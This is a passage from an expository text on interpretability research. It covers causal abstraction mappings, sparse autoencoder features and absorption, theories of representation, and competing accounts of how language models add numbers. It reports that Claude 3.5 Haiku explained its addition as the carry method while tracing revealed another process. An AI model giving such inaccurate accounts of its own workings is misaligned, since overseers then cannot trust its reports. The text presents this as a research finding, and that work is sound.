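Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem without restricting what counts as implementing an algorithm. In the earlier circuit, one unit stores the first comparison and another computes the whole answer. The two units' values are equal exactly when the second pair is the same, so a mapping can recover both comparisons. To change the first comparison to "different", a researcher has to set the first unit to 0 and rewire the second so that it computes whether the second pair is mismatched. Changes like these let a researcher control the circuit exactly as the three-gate model predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the circuit implements the three gates, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

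They argue that people rarely want to explain only the inputs already tested. If a child passes the sameness test with shapes and faces, we would expect from the three-gate model that the child will also pass with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". A good mapping should extend to new inputs in the same way, but there is no reason to expect this of a contrived one that fits only the old inputs.

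Sutter and colleagues have evidence for this contrast. Their complicated mappings worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but accuracy was low on sentences with new names. They describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it needs perfect information about the network and every relevant state. The theorem shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

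Geiger, Harding and Icard add positive evidence from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), by Huang, Tao and colleagues. In one task from this line of research, a language model must say whether a price lies between two numbers. A variant might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars, which should not change the answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict the model's behavior on such variants, including some where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model succeeded when it matched the new input to the algorithm it already used.

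This shows that some mappings provide information about cases beyond those used to find them. But the study used only linear mappings, so it does not show how more complicated ones would have performed. The support is also not fully independent, since Icard is an author of both papers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that contrived mappings are hard to find in practice, and say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with powerful non-linear methods. In the sameness experiments, this is true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object before working out the answer. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. The mappings for other algorithms were learnable, even in untrained networks, so researchers can't assume that contrived mappings will be too hard to find.

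Testing on new inputs is better protection, but the result depends on which new inputs researchers choose. The mapping for the mango sentences passes on new sentences but fails when the names are new, so someone who had tried only new sentences would have accepted it.

A failure on new inputs can also come from an error in the network. Suppose we remove the two units that hold the gaps themselves from the second hidden layer of the undamaged network, leaving y = |d₁ − d₂|. For objects that are 0 or 1, the smaller network still gives every correct answer and agrees with the three gates on all 256 swaps. But for the pairs (3,7) and (1,2), the gaps are 4 and 1. The original network correctly answers "yes", because 3 − 0.99 × 5 is below 0, while the smaller one outputs 3 and answers "no". The mapping for the first comparison is the same in both networks and still correctly classifies (3,7) as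 different, so the error is in the smaller network's last step.

Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart by running the network on the new inputs without swaps. If the network gives wrong answers, as the smaller network does, the three-gate model does not describe a general ability, however good the mapping is. If it gives right answers but the swaps fail, either the mapping is contrived or the network handles the new inputs by a different method. Researchers would then need to look for a mapping that works on the new inputs alone.

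The reply also doesn't specify how complicated a mapping may be. Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer mappings that are native to the way a network works, and they think linear mappings may often qualify. But they mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, so a ban on non-linear mappings would miss some real structure. Linear mappings can also perform part of the computation themselves. Using a linear mapping, Sutter and colleagues sometimes found an interchange accuracy higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task.

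In Sutter and colleagues' largest language model, accuracy with linear mappings rose as the model learned the task, while accuracy with the most complex mapping was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust the linear result but cannot justify this formally. They advise researchers to choose mappings case by case, using linear ones when they have reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise expect the right restriction on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

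## Language-model features that respond to the wrong inputs

Researchers who test for causal abstraction start with an algorithm and look for parts of a network that match it. Others start by splitting a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of features, then work out what each one stands for. They usually split the activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network trained on the language model's activity. A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a very simple model of when a feature is active, and it can fail in much the same ways as the claim that a brain region or a monkey's face cell detects faces.

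### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. While it processes a token, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these lists, and that a model fits in more concepts than the list has numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions:

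1. For each feature, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with 0. This gives the feature's strength.
2. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus another constant, to reconstruct the list.
3. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce two penalties, one for inaccurate reconstruction and one for using features.

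If x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and every direction has a length of 1, training minimises the average of:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

A larger λ makes it more expensive to use features, so fewer are active at once.

Suppose the list has only two numbers, (5.3, 3.6) for one token, and the constant in the second step is zero. A "bridge" feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 5, so it contributes (3, 4). A "fog" feature with the direction (1, 0) has a strength of 2, so it contributes (2, 0), and a "ferry" feature has a strength of 0. The contributions add up to a reconstruction of (5, 4). This leaves a *reconstruction error* of (0.3, −0.4), the part of the activity that the features do not capture.

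Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. The features therefore failed to capture up to 35% of the variation, so even perfect labels would describe only part of the layer's activity.

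The autoencoder does not label its features, so researchers usually read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name what those passages have in common. The label is therefore based on extreme cases and may not fit passages that activate the feature more weakly.

### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A feature can fire when its concept is absent, or fail to fire when its concept is present. Suppose a feature labelled "bridge" fires on 1,000 words in a collection of text, and 900 of them are about bridges. Its *precision*, the share of its firings that fit the label, is 90%. If the collection contains 1,500 words about bridges, its *recall*, the share of those words it fires on, is 60%.

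Researchers can ignore weak activity by counting the feature as firing only above a threshold. In this invented example, most misfires are weak, so a higher threshold removes them, but it also removes many correct responses.

| Threshold | Words it fires on | Of these, about the bridge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activity | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 60% |
| Medium | 750 | 720 | 96% | 48% |
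| High | 300 | 300 | 100% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold cannot raise recall above 60%, because the feature's strength is exactly 0 for the other 600 words about the bridge, as it is for most words about anything else.

Precision also depends on how often the text mentions the bridge. In a collection of the same size with a tenth as many mentions, the feature might still activate on 60% of the words about the bridge, or 90 of 150. But it would also activate on roughly 100 other words, about as many as before, so its precision would drop to 47%. The same label may therefore describe the feature well in a guide to San Francisco but badly in ordinary text.

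### What the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to

Templeton and colleagues tested the precision of four features, labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge", "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure", and "monuments and popular tourist attractions". They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 texts that activated each feature for how well they fitted its label. The texts that activated a feature strongly all fitted well. They chose these four features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the results do not show how well labels fit in general.

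The labels fitted less well when the activity was weak. The bridge feature's strongest responses were nearly all to mentions of the bridge, but its weaker ones included responses to other bridges and tourist attractions. A later version of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), offers two possible reasons. The feature may respond strongly to central examples of its concept and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks, in which case the label is too narrow. Or other features may interfere with it because their directions overlap, in which case some of the activity is noise.

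*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits well only at very high strengths, which account for less than 10% of the feature's activations. Claude 3 Opus had judged the bridge irrelevant to a typical text that activates the feature. One commenter replied that researchers should weight each activation by its strength, because removing weak activity affects the model's predictions less. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model's output. By Strevens's standard, a label can leave out weak responses that make no difference to the output being explained. But the commenter accepted that weak activity has some effect, so researchers need to check whether it makes a difference to each output they want to explain.

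The post also shows why a label's purpose matters. The label fits when a feature is turned up to a high strength, so someone can use the feature this way to make a model talk about a subject. But shutting a system down whenever a "code error" feature fires would cause many false alarms, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

Anthropic's test could not measure recall, because it started from texts on which the features were active. As a simple check, the post suggests searching a collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature fires on it.

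### A feature for S that ignores "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured both precision and recall using the first letter of a word, a property anyone can verify. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They then checked whether published autoencoders for that model had features that tracked each letter.

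None of the autoencoders had features that identified first letters as well as *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property directly from a network's internal activity. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few features active at a time, and the reverse in those with many.

One feature seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the model could correctly name that word's first letter. A different feature, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead.

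Chanin and colleagues tested whether this narrower feature supplied the missing letter. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but the narrower feature was about five times as strong on "short", so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Setting it to 0 damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than doing the same to any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", setting it to 0 no longer had a significant effect.

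They call this *feature absorption*. It happens because the penalty for using features rewards it. Suppose the first number in a list records whether a word starts with S and the second whether it is "short". The activity is (1, 0) for "snake" and (1, 1) for "short". An autoencoder could reconstruct both words perfectly in two ways:

| | "Starts with S" feature on "short" | "Short" feature on "short" | Total strength |
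|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1, direction (1, 0) | 1, direction (0, 1) | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41, direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |

In the second case, the autoencoder computes the strength of the S feature as max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". Training favours this solution because the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is smaller. It works only because "short" always starts with S. If the second property could occur without the first, the combined direction would sometimes give the wrong reconstruction.

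Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general feature into the narrower one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features or with fewer features active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text.

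First letters are an unusual kind of concept, and absorption might be rarer for others. But many concepts researchers care about also have narrower cases. A feature for deception might not activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature, and reading the passages that activate the general feature most strongly would never reveal the gap. Absorption also complicates circuits built from features, because a circuit may need many narrow features to cover what one feature's label seems to cover.

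### Harding's three conditions

When a feature fires on the wrong input, the language model may have made a mistake, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong label. To separate these, we need to know when part of a network represents something at all. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions. A pattern of activity represents a property in a given task if:

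1. The activity carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. The activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The third condition makes the possibility of error part of what it is to represent. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) helps explain this by distinguishing representation from information. Information is whatever someone could learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true. If a feature fires on both the bridge and Alcatraz, its firing correctly indicates that one or the other is in the text. A representation can be false because there is something it is meant to represent.

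Harding proposes a test for each condition. To test the first, researchers train a probe and check whether it can predict the property from the system's activity on new inputs. To test the second, they reduce the information about the property and leave other information unchanged. If the system uses that information, its output should get worse in a way specific to the property. For example, given "the man with the children", a model might assign 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about whether the subject is singular made the two equally likely, that would show the model had been using the information. A switch from "is" to "was" would not show this, because it is a change of tense.

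To test the third condition, researchers look at cases where the system fails and change the activity to indicate the correct value of the property. If this improves the output in the expected way, the activity had misrepresented the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Its activity may indicate that "waltzes" is a verb. If so, changing the activity to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

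Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. If BERT's activity carried no information about parts of speech, it could not misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, and the mistake would need another explanation.

These tests require researchers to change one property without changing any other, but they cannot check every property that a network might record. Harding therefore treats the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate, and holds that the evidence is stronger the closer an experiment comes to the ideal.

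### Telling a misrepresentation from a wrong label

The S feature is inactive on "short", which is a clear case of a wrong label. The language model named the letter correctly, so it made no error that a misrepresentation could explain. A face cell is part of the monkey's brain, but the autoencoder calculates a feature's strength, and the language model never uses that calculation. In the simplified example above, the activity for "short" still has a 1 in the place that records S. The autoencoder gives the feature a strength of 0 because of how it divides up the activity.

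Misfires are harder to classify. Suppose the bridge feature fires on a passage about the prison on Alcatraz. Someone asks the model when the federal prison there opened, and it answers 1937, the year the bridge opened, instead of 1934. Researchers set the feature to 0 and ask again. The example is invented, but each result would suggest a different diagnosis:

| Result of setting the feature to 0 | Likely diagnosis |
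|---|---|
| The model now answers 1934 | It had taken the passage to be about the bridge, which is a misrepresentation |
| The model still answers 1937 | The misfire did not cause this mistake |
| The model no longer knows that Alcatraz is in San Francisco | The feature helps represent something wider, so the label is too narrow |

A second intervention could support the first diagnosis. Researchers could turn up the feature on a passage about another prison. If the model starts to answer with facts about the bridge, later layers use the feature to represent the bridge. If the model starts to mention landmarks all over San Francisco, a broader label is better.

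Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* provides some evidence of this kind for the real feature. Researchers turned the bridge feature up, and the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. This supports the label and shows that the direction affects behaviour. But according to the forum post, Anthropic set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, while the doubtful cases are those where the feature is only weakly active. Setting it to a tenth of its normal maximum would give better evidence of what the model does with a passage on Alcatraz.

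These tests assume that we can say what a feature is meant to represent. Philosophers call the difficulty of doing this the *disjunction problem*, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor. If a state occurs in response to both the bridge and Alcatraz, we need a reason to say that it represents the bridge and sometimes errs, rather than that it represents "the bridge or Alcatraz" and is always right. Otherwise, a researcher could make any label fit by adding the misfires to it. The same problem arose with the damaged network in the sameness task, because a slightly different model fitted it without error.

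The network's later steps help to answer this. If the model then gives the bridge's opening date for Alcatraz, "the bridge or Alcatraz" describes what activates the feature but not how the model uses it. In the damaged network, later steps could not show which description was right, because they used the faulty comparison in the same way under either one. Some misfires of language-model features may be equally hard to classify.

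### Whether a representation has to be able to err

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) drops Harding's third condition. He holds that an internal state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.

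He objects that accuracy does not explain success by itself, nor does inaccuracy explain failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while an accurate map will reliably mislead someone who lines it up the wrong way round.

Neither map shows that a representation could be incapable of error. Harding requires only that a state be able to misrepresent, and the bad map clearly does. The example is more of a problem for her test, because correcting the map's side streets would not improve a journey along the highways, so the test would not detect the misrepresentation. Harding says that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. An improvement after a correction is therefore good evidence of misrepresentation, but the activity may have been inaccurate even if performance doesn't improve.

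Yetman also objects to Harding tying representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should help to explain every journey someone makes with it. The bridge feature's response to Alcatraz is harmful when the question is about dates, but it might help when the question is which city the prison is near. Harding would let researchers call the same activity a misrepresentation in the first task and useful information in the second, while Yetman would require a single account of what the feature represents that covers both.

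### Doubts about representation in language models

Some researchers doubt that language models represent anything in this sense. Yetman discusses the view that these models are look-up tables that store patterns from their training text and retrieve them with some randomness. A table of products up to 12 × 12 contains no answer for 13 × 12, so researchers can test the view by giving a network inputs unlike its training data.

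Yetman describes two such tests. In one, researchers trained a network on records of moves in the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible lines of play. On games that included the missing lines, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for a network trained without the gap. In the other, a language model saw 60 examples that paired colour codes with colour names, then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. It did about as well (36%) when researchers rotated all the codes, which changed each pairing but kept the relations between colours the same, but only 13% when they shuffled the pairings at random.

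A sceptic can reply that a looser look-up table, which groups similar inputs and retrieves a similar answer, would also handle new inputs. Yetman answers that the groups would themselves be learned representations of the inputs. This answer makes the sceptic's position harder to state, but it also weakens the requirements for counting as a representation. He accepts that success on new inputs does not prove that a system uses representations, though he thinks it makes the look-up table view very implausible in these cases. Even if he is right, the tests concern whole networks and do not show that any particular feature represents what it is labelled as representing.

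*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives a different reason for doubt. Under most theories of representation in animals, an internal state must have causal links to the world and a function that natural selection gave it to count as a representation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their links to the world are indirect, and it is unclear whether training can give their internal states functions. The abstract concludes that existing theories are unlikely to apply to AI systems without changes, and that language models may represent only human representations of the world.

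If that is right, it changes which responses count as errors. Suppose a novel describes a Golden Gate Bridge on Mars. A feature that represents mentions of the bridge is correct to fire, but one that represents the presence of the actual bridge may not be. The doubt about functions is more fundamental, because a feature without a function isn't supposed to do anything and so can't make an error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* replies that the relevant functions can come from sources other than biological evolution. Harding avoids the issue by letting researchers specify the task, so the standard of correctness depends on their choice.

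Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that networks have representations but question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into features. Larger autoencoders often split a feature into narrower ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Splitting does not account for every difference between autoencoders, however. The forum post identified counterparts in Anthropic's largest autoencoder for only seven of 22 safety-related features from its smallest. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's published list was probably incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

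Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On that view, splitting L into two features is harmless and may even help someone studying capital letters. Absorption is still a defect, because someone who relied on the "starts with S" label would predict that the model does not register the first letter of "short", when the model's answer shows that it does.

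## How language models add numbers and why several partial explanations survive

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gives 95 as the answer to 36 + 59. When asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features that were active while the model answered and found evidence of a different method. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

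Other researchers have studied addition in other language models and have given different accounts of it. In one, the network stores numbers on a coil and adds them by rotation. In another, it relies on thousands of narrow rules, none of which could find the answer alone. Every account predicts 95, so researchers can't tell from correct answers which one is right. Small sums are still unusually easy to investigate, because researchers can record what a feature or neuron does for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

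### Two paths to 95

According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku works on two aspects of 36 + 59 in parallel:

1. Features for the approximate size of the numbers activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92".
2. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
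3. The two results together activate features for 95.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so a rough estimate is good enough if it is within 5 of the true sum. With an estimate of 89, the closest such number would be 85. A child who forgot to carry the 1 would also answer 85, so even a wrong answer might not reveal the method.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested this account by setting groups of features in Claude to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the "ends in 6" group also suppressed the later features for the last digit, but left the "sum is near 92" group mostly intact. This is evidence against Claude using the school method, in which the size of the answer depends partly on a carry from the last digits.

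The altered answers are less informative. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. The school method can also account for this answer, because 9 + 9 = 18 carries a 1, just as 6 + 9 = 15 does. With "ends in 9" suppressed, Claude answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such results.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers that end in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows that Claude uses the same feature outside plain arithmetic, but again adding either pair of final digits carries a 1.

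A sharper test would remove the carry. Suppose researchers replaced the last-digit features in 36 + 59 with those for two numbers that end in 1. The school method would give 82, because 3 + 5 is 8 and 1 + 1 carries nothing. If the estimate stayed near 92, the two paths would instead give 92.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect features for pairs of endings. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold. If one part of the total, u(a), comes from the first number and the other, v(b), comes from the second, then:

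[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each number and fires when the total is above zero. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't mean "the sum is 5". Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the network needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and representing their sum.

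### A readable stand-in for the network

Claude's individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues traced the paths through a more readable *replacement model*. Language models have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each token. The method replaces only the MLP layers:

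1. Researchers train a network of sparse features to reproduce the output of the MLP layers.
2. They put these features in place of the MLP layers and keep the original attention layers.
3. For one prompt, they fix the attention as it was in the original and add an error term wherever the features' output differs from the original's.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weakest contributions.
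5. They group and label the remaining features by hand.
6. They change the corresponding activity in the original model to test the account.

Before the third step, the stand-in only roughly copies the original model. The largest stand-in for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model for 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure is for the small model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%.

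After the third step, the stand-in matches the original exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence for the two paths. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same changes inside both networks and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew in the layers after that.

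Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they explain only a small fraction of the mechanism. There is no measurement of how much of Claude's addition the two paths account for. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this for their simplified diagrams, which leave out necessary but dull parts such as features for "this is a maths problem". They also mislabelled some features at first. For example, they thought the feature for endings of 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", and corrected this only after plotting its activity on every pair of numbers.

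### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how networks store numbers. They studied three openly available models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums. Their model of a stored number a is a generalised helix, a coil with several rates of turning:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

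The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each later pair of entries gives the position of a dial's hand, which makes a full turn every T numbers. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the "Clock" algorithm that earlier researchers found in very small networks.

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
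| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The steadily growing entry separates 95 from 195. The other dials are useful because neighbouring numbers on the last dial are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers on the dial with ten numbers are 36° apart, which makes that error less likely.

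A network could add the angles with a standard identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For the dial with ten numbers, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the networks use identities like this one, but they could not isolate the calculation.

Researchers tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then inserting activity for the original number. They measured how much this raised the *logit* of the original answer, the raw score that determines how likely the model is to output it. Inserting the full original activity raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer, and inserting the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no causal relevance,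 so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

With about 1% of its neurons intact and the others set to their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of prompts. Replacing the inputs to the intact neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with their real inputs. But the helix did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

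### A bag of narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same networks, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3. They concluded that these models do arithmetic with many neurons that each apply a simple *heuristic*, a rule that narrows down the answer, rather than with a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. One neuron fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also those of many wrong answers.

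Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59. One neuron fires because the sum is between 90 and 99, and it adds 1 to the logit of every number in that range. Another fires because the sum ends in 5, and it adds 1 to the logit of every number ending in 5. The logit of 95 therefore increases by 2, while no other number's logit increases by more than 1. A third neuron might fire because 36 is even and pass that information to later layers without favouring any answer directly.

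In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for high performance on each of the four arithmetic operations. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic. A match required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and those the heuristic covered, so a neuron could match a heuristic without following it exactly.

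Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several heuristics support each answer. When the researchers instead switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their heuristics applied to a particular problem, Pythia's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

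The errors are harder to explain. On average, more neurons matched the problems Llama got wrong than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker when Llama failed.

### How to score a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues also calculated how well a circuit performs without the rest of the network. They took this measure, faithfulness, from Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of GPT-2 small. That study identified a small set of attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, that the model uses to complete sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. For arithmetic, the score is:

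F = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_whole − S_none)

S is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. S_whole is the value of S in the intact network, which is 1 when the network answers correctly. S_circuit is its value when the researchers replace activity outside the circuit with that activity's average over arithmetic problems, and S_none is its value when they replace all of the network's activity in this way. If S_none were 0.2 and S_circuit were 0.968, the score would be (0.968 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues report an average score of 0.96 for Llama 3 8B.

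A circuit with a score of 0.96 can get far fewer than 96% of problems right. In this example, it would get every problem wrong if the correct answer always had a logit of 9.68 and some wrong answer always had a logit of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that 1% of neurons could complete 80% of prompts is easier to interpret because it counts correct answers.

The score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. Suppose part of the network outside the circuit only signals that a sum is coming. Replacing that part's activity with its average over arithmetic problems preserves the signal, which helps the circuit. Setting the activity to zero removes the signal, and the model might output a word instead of a number. If S_circuit then dropped to 0.6 and S_none to 0.1, the score for the same circuit would be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

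Which number is correct depends on what is being explained. Averages are reasonable for explaining why the model answers 95 rather than 94, because both answers come from sums. To explain why it answers with a number at all, the circuit would need to include the part that detects the sum.

The score also depends on the baseline. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, replaced all the attention heads and MLP neurons for S_none, but only some neurons in the later layers for S_circuit. Their score for the selected neurons may therefore include the effect of the untouched attention heads and early layers. It can show that these neurons are sufficient within the later layers, but not that they are sufficient within the whole network.

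### Whether the accounts compete

The accounts overlap more than their names suggest:

| | School method | Two paths | Rotation | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | Feature for endings of 6 and 9 | Dial with ten numbers | Neurons for sums that end in 5 |
| Size | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 | Feature for sums near 92 | Steady growth and the dial with 100 numbers | Neurons for ranges such as 90 to 99 |
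| Networks tested | None of those in this row | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer model | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |

A neuron can turn a dial into a heuristic by applying a threshold. Suppose a neuron receives the wave cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. This equals 1 if the sum ends in 5 and about 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, so with a threshold of 0.9 the neuron fires only for sums that end in 5. A slower wave, cos(2π(s − 95)/100), is above 0.95 for sums from 90 to 100, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.95 responds to that range. It would also respond to sums from 190 up, unless the steadily growing part of the helix prevented this.

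Rotation and heuristics can therefore describe the same network, since rotation describes how it stores numbers and heuristics describe what its neurons do with them. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as similar to those of Nikankin and colleagues, and as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. But some of their features, such as one for sums that start with 9, do not fit a description in terms of waves, so the helix may leave out part of the mechanism.

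Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence so far for combining the accounts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model stores the months in a circle, so it could have found the answer by moving six places around that circle. Interchange interventions suggested that it instead adds 6 to 8, the number for August, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant activity from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high also count.

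Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer 18 MLP's neurons. They form separate groups, each computing the sum for a dial with a particular number of steps. This connects the helix to individual neurons and narrows down where the addition happens, which Kantamneni and Tegmark had left open. The explanation is still incomplete, because the researchers had to set the dials to ten times their usual strength to control the answer. They think other activity may also affect the answer.

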